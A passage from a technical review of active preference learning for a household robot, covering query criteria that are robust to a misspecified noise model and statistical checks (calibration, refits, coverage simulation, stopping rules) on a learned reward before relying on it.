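The regression barely improved. The A/B test improved by a third, but most of that seems to come from the cautious update rather than the design. At an α of 0.147, the max-min design put all 100 people in group B and had an error of 0.071. A rival criterion, also built on tempered posteriors, split them 39 to 61, close to the 41 to 59 split of ordinary information gain, and had an error of 0.076. The max-min design's one-sided split also illustrates the paper's warning that worst-case designs can be too conservative.

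If the noise model is right, setting α = 0.5 doubles the number of answers the robot needs before it can report a given standard error. The estimate itself is only slightly worse, apart from a stronger pull towards the prior, because the robot asks nearly the same questions. The experimenter must also choose α in advance, and Abdulsamad and colleagues leave open how to adjust it as data accumulate.

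### Questions that resemble later use

In Sloman and colleagues' experiments, adaptive questions did harm because they were unlike the situations in which the learner would later make predictions. Sloman and two other researchers have since built the resemblance into the query criterion. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by splitting the error of a misspecified learner into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best prediction the model could make and f̂ the prediction it has learned. Averaged over the situations of later use,

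error = average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

No choice of questions can change the first term, which measures the error of the best-fitting model. The second is the usual error from limited data. The third depends on whether these two errors have the same sign. For example, if the true probability of a yes is 0.5, the best-fitting model gives 0.6, and the learned model gives 0.7, then the terms are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, which add up to the squared error of 0.04. If the learned model instead gives 0.5, the third term is −0.02 and the total is zero.

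Their criterion, R-IDeA, multiplies the information gain of a question by two factors:

1 − λ × (mismatch after adding the question)/(mismatch before), and
σ(|f̂ − g| − τ).

The mismatch is a statistical distance between the questions asked so far and a sample of later situations, so the upper factor favors representative questions. In the lower factor, g is a second model, trained to fit the answers collected so far while differing from f̂ by at least τ. It stands in for f̄, which is unknown.

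The argument for the lower factor has a gap. Tang and colleagues want to ask questions where the two errors have the same sign, because correcting the learned prediction helps most there. They state a theorem that a large enough difference between the learned prediction f̂ and the best fit f̄ guarantees this, but the size of the difference doesn't determine its sign. If the truth is 0.5 and the best fit is 0.6, a learned value of 0.1 is far from the best fit, yet the errors have opposite signs. The factor is easier to defend as a preference for questions on which two plausible models disagree.

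The tests were three simulations, all of them regression problems and none with preference data.

| Task | Questions | What the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fit y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² | 10 | Assumed a straight line |
| Locate two signal sources | 30 | Wrong background level and signal strengths |
| Predict a drug's concentration over 24 hours | 10 | Assumed two absorption rates when there was one |

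With well-chosen settings, R-IDeA had the lowest error in all three tasks, and in the straight-line task ordinary information gain did worse than random questions. The reason for R-IDeA's advantage is less clear. For a straight line fitted to a parabola, the third error term is exactly zero because the best line's errors are uncorrelated with any other line over the test range, so the improvement must have come from the second term. In the other two tasks, R-IDeA's questions were the least representative of any method's, so representativeness can't explain its lower error there.

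R-IDeA's performance also depends heavily on its settings. It did worse than random questions with λ = 0.25 in the drug task and in a harder version of the straight-line task, and with λ = 1 in the source task. A user would have to choose λ and τ without knowing the truth. When the model was right, R-IDeA had no measurable disadvantage. All methods then ended with similar errors in the polynomial task, and R-IDeA learned faster than random questioning in the other two.

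A preference learner that adopts this criterion takes on a different risk, from unmodelled lapses in the human's answers. Most of the trade-offs a household robot meets are probably easy, so a representative set of questions contains many easy ones, and an unmodelled lapse does the most damage on easy questions. The robot should add a lapse term to its likelihood before using this criterion.

### Mixing in random queries

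Survey researchers face a similar problem when they can afford to question only some people and use a predictive model to fill in the rest. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, study a method that surveys people more often where the model seems unsure. If person i has a probability πᵢ of selection, the estimate of the population average is

average of [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ)sᵢ/πᵢ],

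where fᵢ is the model's prediction, Yᵢ the person's answer, and sᵢ is 1 if they were surveyed and 0 if not. Dividing by πᵢ undoes the selection, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. Its variance is another matter. The part that depends on the sampling rule is proportional to the average of eᵢ²/πᵢ, where eᵢ² is the expected squared error of the prediction, and this becomes very large when the model is confidently wrong about someone who has a tiny chance of selection.

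Suppose the budget covers 20% of the population. The model's predictions appear uncertain for half of the people, with a squared error of 0.25, and nearly certain for the other half. The table shows the average of e²/π when the squared error in the "certain" half is 0.0007, which would justify the predictions' confidence, and when it is actually 0.05.

| Chance of selection (unsure, certain) | Confidence justified | Confidence misplaced |
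|---|---|---|
| Active: 38%, 2% | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Halfway: 29%, 11% | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Uniform: 20%, 20% | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Going halfway raises the variance by a quarter if the confidence was justified, but does better than both of the other rules if it was misplaced. Li and colleagues instead choose the mixture from the data. They use part of the budget for an initial sample, estimate the errors from it, and pick the mixture with the lowest variance under the worst errors within a set distance of those estimates. When the estimates are unreliable, their mixture moves close to uniform sampling.

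With enough data and a consistent estimate of the best mixture, the method's variance is provably no higher than that of active or uniform sampling. In tests on a post-election survey, census records of age and income, and three text-annotation tasks, with 500 trials at each budget, the method was essentially never worse than either alternative and sometimes much better than both. Its confidence intervals kept their intended 90% coverage. On the election survey, mixing the probabilities geometrically, by multiplying and rescaling them, worked better than the averaging used in the table. The method is sensitive to the set of errors it guards against, and too large a set pushes it needlessly close to uniform sampling.

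None of this involved pairwise preferences, and the household robot can't copy it directly. A robot that always asks the highest-scoring question selects every other question with probability zero, and it can't divide by zero. It can fix this by asking a random question with some probability ε and the highest-scoring one otherwise. This also limits how unrepresentative the questions can be. Tang and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to the largest ratio between how often a situation arises in later use and how often the learner asks about it. If the random questions cover situations as often as they arise in later use, that ratio can't exceed 1/ε, which is 5 when a fifth of the questions are random.

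The next table shows what mixing does for the person with θ = 5 and β = 1. Random offers are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, and the other offers in the first three rows are exact ties.

| Questions | Information per answer, plain logistic | Information per answer, 1-second coin-flip zone | Answers needed if the logistic rule was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 times |
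| 20% random | 0.22 | 0.02 | 1.1 times |
| 50% random | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.4 times |
| All random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5 times |
| Just over 1 s either side of the tie | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.3 times |

Random questions are a poor defence against a fault the robot has anticipated. With 20% random offers, an answer from the indifferent person carries about a thirteenth of the information that it would under the worst-case rule. But random questions don't require the robot to identify the fault in advance, and they add only 14% to the number of answers needed. A random offer also provides, on average, 64% of the maximum information that any offer could provide about β, so the same questions help to measure the noise. In tasks with several weights, a separate fit to the answers from random questions can recover the direction of the reward even with the wrong link function, provided the random pairs have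 the balanced distribution that Li and Duan's theorem requires.

How many random questions to mix in with the adaptive ones depends on which part of the model is in doubt. In the experiments described earlier, a preference function of the wrong form seemed to harm adaptive querying more than faulty answers did, so there is less reason to ask random questions when only the person's consistency is in doubt and not the robot's features.

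### Letting the noise depend on the pair

The criteria so far keep the assumed noise model and hedge against it. Nadagouda and colleagues replace it with the model described earlier, in which nearly identical items and very different ones are both hard to compare. The probability that a person with ideal point w prefers item p to item q is

σ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (s √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) ),

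where s sets the overall noise.

The learner then constructs the best pair directly instead of scoring a long list of pairs. It places the pair's midpoint at the current estimate of w, which makes the two answers equally likely, and separates the items along the direction in which it is most uncertain. A one-dimensional search finds the distance between them. If only a fixed set of items is available, the learner shortlists the pairs that lose the least information relative to the ideal pair and scores those in full.

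With a single feature, the best separation has a simple form. If the estimate is off by e and the items lie r either side of it, the expression inside σ has size

(1/s) √(8/(r²/e² + 6 + e²/r²)),

which is largest when r = e. The items should be as far from the estimate as the estimate is likely to be from the truth. With s = 0.5, the person then answers correctly 88% of the time, compared with 63% if r is ten times too large or ten times too small.

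Suppose a person's ideal driving speed is either 4.5 or 5.5 metres per second. The table compares the information gain, in bits, of a moderate pair and an extreme pair. The constant-noise model gives the choice probability as σ of the difference in squared distances.

| Speeds offered | Constant noise is right | Distance-dependent noise is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

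A learner that picks the moderate pair when the noise is really constant gets about a sixth of the available information. One that makes the opposite mistake and picks the extreme pair gets about a ninth. Neither choice is safe by default, so it is worth first repeating a few questions at different separations to see which noise model fits.

With this model, the learner also ends up asking about nearly identical items, which Nadagouda and colleagues set out to avoid. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the choice probability unchanged, so as the learner's error shrinks, the items in the best pair get closer together. The model still predicts 88% correct answers when the speeds differ by a thousandth of a metre per second. A fixed minimum of noise in the denominator, or a minimum separation between the items, would prevent such queries.

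Unlike the methods above, this one has been tried on preference problems. Nadagouda and colleagues tested it on simulated preferences, a dataset of text summaries and the tuning of a simulated mobile robot's controller.

### Assuming what the person attends to

Noise can also depend on which features the person notices. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may be careful around the laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with such demonstrations and uses an existing method to sort the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts afresh on the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights on the irrelevant ones are near zero. It is then most uncertain about the poorly taught features, so it asks about those when it chooses queries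 to maximise information gain.

The robot also tells the person which features to focus on, and changes its noise model to match. Each feature l gets its own rationality coefficient on each query:

P(A) = σ(Σ βₗwₗ(φₗ(A) − φₗ(B))).

The coefficient is positive for the features the robot mentioned and zero for all the others, as though the person couldn't see them.

If people don't follow the instruction to consider only one feature, their answers can teach the robot the opposite of what they want. Suppose path A keeps the cup further from a person than path B does, which raises its reward by 1, but passes closer to the laptop, which lowers it by 2. Someone who considers only the distance from the person picks A 73% of the time. Someone who still considers the laptop despite the instruction picks A 27% of the time. Because the robot has set the laptop's coefficient to zero, it infers from the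 second person's answers that they want the cup closer to people.

The query criterion offers no protection because it ignores differences in features whose coefficient is zero, so a pair that matches on the laptop feature scores no better than one that differs widely on it. Choosing only pairs that nearly match on the unmentioned features would make the answers depend much less on compliance, but would leave fewer pairs to choose from. The zero coefficients also mean that no number of these answers can correct the robot if it wrongly classes a feature as irrelevant.

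Merker and colleagues tested the method on preference queries in two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and carrying coffee near a laptop. Each task had 50,000 candidate motions and 10 initial demonstrations. The corrected starting belief beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. That gain doesn't require the attention assumption, since a robot can use the corrected belief without giving instructions. The simulated people followed instructions perfectly, so the simulations don't test what happens when people don't. In a user study, the corrected belief and the instructions each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together, which suggests that people comply at least partly.

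If the person giving the original demonstrations was equally careful about every feature, the robot discards what those demonstrations revealed about the features it misclassified as poorly taught. It then has to ask for that information again.

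## Checking a learned reward before relying on it

Suppose the household robot asks 40 near ties, interprets the answers with β̂ = 1.5, and reports that θ is 5.0 seconds per centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.21. It is deciding whether to take a detour that adds 4.6 seconds for each centimetre of extra clearance, which is worthwhile only if θ exceeds 4.6. By the robot's estimate, there is a 3% chance that θ is below 4.6, and the 90% interval runs from 4.65 to 5.35.

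If the person's β is 1, the overestimation ratio k is 1.5. The variance is then three times as large by the long-run formula k/(2 − k), so the standard deviation is 0.37 and the chance that θ is below 4.6 is 14%. For a session of 40 queries, the recursion behind that formula gives a standard deviation of 0.33 and a chance of 11%. The report looks the same whether β is 1 or 1.5, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to check it.

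### Predict answers to random questions

The check starts with new questions drawn at random from the situations the robot will face later. Sloman and colleagues also measured a learner's error over those situations. The robot predicts each answer and leaves the answers out of its fit. The 40 near ties won't work for this check because their predicted odds are roughly even at every value of β̂.

The robot then groups the questions by predicted reward difference and plots the observed share of yeses against the predicted share. The table shows the results it would get with unlimited answers. In every row except position bias, the robot assumes β̂ = 1 and has learned θ = 5. The true β is 1 in every row except the second. The pattern for positive differences mirrors the one shown, except in the rows for position bias and the ten-centimetre offers.

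| How the person answers | Yes at 0 s | Yes at −0.5 s | Yes at −2 s | Yes at −4 s | Yes at −8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 50% | 38% | 12% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Lower rationality, β = 2/3 | 50% | 42% | 21% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Normal curve, slope matched | 50% | 38% | 10% | 0.6% | almost never |
| Lapses in 10% of answers | 50% | 39% | 16% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Position bias of 0.4, options in the other order | 31% | 21% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
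| Indifference zone of 1 s, coin flip inside | 50% | 50% | 27% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Noise that grows with D, ten-centimetre offers | 50% | 49% | 45% | 40% | 32% |

An overestimated β and lapses look alike at −4 seconds but differ by a factor of ten at −8 seconds, so the random questions need to include some very easy ones to tell them apart. A wrong link function shows up only in rare mistakes, which few sessions are long enough to measure. An indifference zone flattens the middle of the plot and brings the ends back towards the prediction. If the robot's estimate froze at 5.8 seconds, the flat stretch would run from −0.2 to 1.8 seconds instead of being centred on zero.

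Position bias is easy to miss because the robot's predictions match this person's answers perfectly until it swaps the options and plots the two orders separately. Noise that grows with the dissimilarity D is also visible only if the robot plots similar and dissimilar pairs separately.

### How many random questions it takes

A plot from few answers can mislead. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, a guide for medical researchers, shows 100 simulated calibration curves for a model that predicts whether hospital patients deteriorate. The model's predictions were exactly right, but the curves varied widely because each came from only 100 patients. For the robot, if the predicted rate for a group of 20 answers is 50%, the observed rate will often fall anywhere from 30% to 70%.

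A regression uses the answers more efficiently than a plot. The robot fits

log-odds of a yes = a + b × (β̂ × predicted reward difference)

to the new answers. If the noise model is right, a is 0 and b is 1. If only the coefficient is wrong, b is 1/k, which is 0.67 in the worked case. Medical statisticians call b the calibration slope. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derive sample sizes for estimating it and for detecting a departure from a target value.

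The next table shows how many answers are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fault in a person with θ = 5 and β = 1. The rows for k come from a likelihood-ratio test of b = 1 at the 5% level, with offers spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Fault | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| k = 1.25 | about 540 random offers |
| k = 1.5 | about 160 random offers |
| k = 2 | about 50 random offers |
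| Position bias of 0.4 | about 200 near ties, half in each order |
| Lapses in 10% of answers | 32 offers at 20 seconds, to see at least one mistake |

With 40 random questions, the robot would detect k = 1.5 only 29% of the time, so passing such a short test is only weak evidence against an error of that size. Pooling answers from several people can show whether β̂ is too high on average, but not for which people. A single mistake is also hard to interpret. *Psychophysics with children* equates one error in 16 very easy trials with a lapse rate of 12.5%, but the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from 0.3% to 60%.

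For such tests in medicine, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar rule of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, but found that sample sizes based on simulation were more reliable. In the robot example, counting outcomes is not enough, because 160 random offers and 160 near ties would each produce about 80 yeses and 80 noes, but the near ties would reveal almost nothing about the slope.

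### Refit under other noise models

The next check is to refit the original answers under a grid of values for β̂, the lapse rate, the width of the indifference zone and the link function. If the robot always showed the options in the same order, the grid should also include position bias. The robot should vary β̂ and the lapse rate across the grid rather than rely on a joint fit, because answers about nearly tied options don't distinguish the two.

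For near ties, the fit depends almost entirely on the average offer and the share of offers accepted. Two very different sessions could have produced the reported 5.0 seconds. In one, the offers averaged 4.8 seconds and the person accepted 23 of the 40. In the other, they averaged 5.2 seconds and the person accepted 17. The table gives the refitted θ and the resulting probability that it exceeds 4.6, calculated without the prior.

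| Assumption in the refit | Offers averaged 4.8 s | Offers averaged 5.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| β̂ = 1.5 | 5.00 s, 97% | 5.00 s, 97% |
| β̂ = 1 | 5.10 s, 94% | 4.90 s, 83% |
| β̂ = 0.5 | 5.40 s, 90% | 4.60 s, 50% |
| β̂ = 1, lapses in 10% of answers | 5.13 s, 94% | 4.87 s, 78% |
| β̂ = 1, gradual indifference zone of 1 s | 5.18 s, 93% | 4.82 s, 71% |
| β̂ = 1, gradual indifference zone of 2 s | 5.51 s, 89% | 4.49 s, 44% |
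| β̂ = 1, bias of 0.4 towards accepting | 4.70 s, 62% | 4.50 s, 38% |

A normal curve with the same slope as β̂ = 1 gives the same results as the second row.

The sweep should report what the robot would do as well as how far the estimate of θ moves. Suppose the robot takes the detour whenever θ is more likely than not to exceed 4.6. After the first session, the estimate moves by up to half a second, but the robot takes the detour in every row. After the second, a similar movement in the other direction changes the robot's behaviour in the last two rows and leaves β̂ = 0.5 exactly on the boundary. If the household wants 95% certainty before it accepts detours, neither session provides it once β̂ drops to 1.

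Checking behaviour requires a list of the decisions the robot will face. Hong and colleagues chose to measure errors in the reward's parameters because a learner may not know its later environment, and some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards. A robot that will face unknown trade-offs should therefore report the whole range of θ. The sweep also can't show which row is right, since a free θ lets every row fit the near ties about equally well. The random questions are needed to tell which rows are more plausible.

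Refitting can improve the estimate too. In simulations reported in *Psychophysics with children*, fitting the whole choice curve after an adaptive session gave less biased thresholds for inattentive observers than the running estimates, even when the fit assumed no lapses. In the worked case, refitting with β̂ = 1 removes the anchoring on early offers and lowers the estimate's standard deviation slightly, from 0.33 to 0.32.

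### Rerun the whole query loop

A refit shows how the answer depends on the noise model, but not how often the robot's interval contains the true reward, which is called its coverage. To measure coverage, the developer simulates people from each plausible alternative noise model and has the robot question them from the beginning, with its own β̂, query rule and stopping rule. A thousand runs measure the coverage of the 90% interval to within about three percentage points.

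The next table shows rough estimates, from the near-tie recursion, of what such a simulation would produce after 40 queries if the first offer is close to θ. The last column is for a robot that assumes β̂ = 0.7.

| Simulated person | Coverage with β̂ = 1.5 (interval ±0.35 s) | Coverage with β̂ = 0.7 (interval ±0.74 s) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1.5 | 90% | over 99% |
| β = 1 | 71% | 97% |
| β = 1, lapses in 10% of answers | 65% | 96% |
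| β = 1, gradual indifference zone of 1 s | 58% | 93% |
| β = 1, bias of 0.4, always the same order | 42% | 85% |

The lower β̂ protects against every fault except position bias, at the cost of an interval twice as wide.

Keeping the 40 offers already collected and simulating only new answers to them would make the robot look much better than it is. Suppose the offers averaged 4.8 seconds and the simulated person has θ = 5 and β = 1. With the offers fixed, the estimates scatter around 4.93 with a standard deviation of 0.21, exactly as the robot reports, and coverage appears to be 88%. The actual coverage is 71% because early answers affect later offers, and fixing the offers removes this feedback.

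Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues measured choice curves in 260 people for tests of depth perception, then simulated adaptive sessions with observers drawn from the results. They recommend assuming a spread between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the population, which gives a curve shallower than most people's. Assuming a much shallower curve than that made the estimates worse. They scored bias and scatter, not coverage, so a developer who relies on intervals would have to repeat the exercise with coverage as the target.

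Clinical trials that change their treatment allocation as results come in have the same problem. *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Burnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the coverage of standard confidence intervals is often too low after such trials, though it can also be too high. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026), a review of the health literature, concludes that researchers should evaluate the allocation rule and the analysis together, including bias and coverage.

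### Robust variances and the bootstrap

Statisticians who doubt a model often use a *sandwich* variance, which replaces the scatter the model predicts with the scatter in the data. For the robot, with a β̂ of 1.5, this leaves the standard deviation at 0.21. The formula combines the curvature of the log-likelihood, β̂²/4 per answer, with the average squared slope, β̂²(y − ½)². Since y is 0 or 1, the squared slope at a tie is also β̂²/4, whatever the person's true β. The sandwich variance is therefore 4/(β̂²n), the same as the model's own variance.

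The ordinary *bootstrap* draws 40 question-and-answer pairs from the session with replacement, refits θ and repeats. It too gives about 0.21 if the offers are close together, because resampling the pairs breaks the link between each answer and the next offer. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, explain that neither this method nor resampling in blocks applies directly when each observation depends on the entire history.

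When the model is misspecified, the best-fitting reward depends on which questions are asked. With independent data, a sandwich variance still gives valid confidence intervals for the best fit, but *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas, 2025) notes that no such result exists for adaptively collected data. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) shows that under misspecification, standard estimates from such data may not even converge to the best fit.

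The usual correction is to weight each answer by the probability of that question in later use, divided by the probability with which the learner chose it. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) uses the square root of such a ratio, which stabilises the variance and gives valid confidence intervals, including for logistic regression. Leiner and colleagues point out that square-root weights work when the model is correct, but that when the model is wrong, only weighting by the full ratio still estimates the intended quantity.

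Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, prove that the full ratio gives a valid sandwich variance if the selection probabilities also settle as data accumulate. They study algorithms that choose a treatment for each person and learn from the outcomes. Under a wrong model, rules that always take the top-scoring option may never settle, and repeated runs can oscillate or end in different places. The robot's estimate can likewise end in different places when the person is indifferent, because their random answers determine where it stops changing. Guo and Xu find that smooth random selection is more stable. Leiner and colleagues drop the requirement that the probabilities settle and estimate the changing variance at each step.

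To use either method, the robot has to mix in random questions, as in the previous section, and record the probability of selecting each question. Even then, the interval covers the best-fitting reward, which for a person with a position bias is 5.4 seconds instead of the true 5. Only the simulation checks whether the interval covers the true reward.

The simulation also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the simulated person's parameters. Cho and colleagues show that using the best estimates can fail even in a simple trial that tests two treatments equally and then gives everyone the one that did better. When the treatments are equally good, small errors in the estimated means change how often each one is selected, which distorts the distribution the simulation is meant to reproduce. They restore valid intervals by deliberately raising some of the estimates. For the robot, a simple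 precaution is to run the simulation over a range of θ and β and report the lowest coverage.

### Audit the decision to stop

The simulation should also include the robot's decision to stop, as in the procedure that *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) proposes for adaptive trials, though it only conjectures that the resulting intervals are approximately valid. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when even the best question has

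information gain − cost < 0.

The paper offers a proof that this stopping rule is optimal. The proof compares stopping with asking a list of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a robot that chooses each question based on the last answer. It also uses the assumed noise model to calculate information gain. In the paper's simulations, the rule stopped at nearly the best time, but the simulated people followed that same noise model.

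For the household robot, the best one-centimetre offer gives an information gain of about β̂²Var(θ)/8 nats. After n near ties, the robot reports a variance of 4/(β̂²n), so β̂ cancels and the gain is about 1/(2n). After 40 questions, the gain is about 0.0125 nats, or 0.018 bits. If the robot stops asking when the gain falls to 0.018 bits, it stops after about 40 questions whether the person is careful or careless.

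The choice of cost still depends on the assumed β̂. Bıyık and colleagues tuned theirs on 100 simulated users so that the robot would stop once the accuracy of the learned weights had levelled off. If the household robot's developers tune the cost on simulated people with β = 1.5 and aim for a standard deviation of 0.21, they will get a cost of 0.018 bits and a session of 40 questions. A person with β = 1 would need 90 questions to reach the same accuracy, even if the robot used the correct β̂, so the rule stops 50 questions too early. A rule that stops when the reported standard deviation falls to 0.21 has the same problem.

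An overestimated β̂ can also directly reduce the calculated gain if the robot values only information about its decision. After 40 near ties, with θ estimated at 5.0, a robot with β̂ = 1.5 is 97% sure that θ exceeds 4.6 and expects the next answer to provide 0.0028 bits about that. With the correct β̂ of 1, it would be 90% sure and expect 0.0063 bits. If it stops when the expected gain is below 0.004 bits, the overestimate makes it stop when it would otherwise ask another question.

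Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues cite a recommendation from perception research to underestimate the slope whenever the data determine when a session ends. A developer can check a finished session by recomputing its stopping point with the lowest β that is plausible given the answers to the random questions. If that β is 1 and the refitted estimate stays at 5.0, the robot needs to ask 68 near-tie questions in total to be 95% sure that the detour is worthwhile, so it should ask 28 more.
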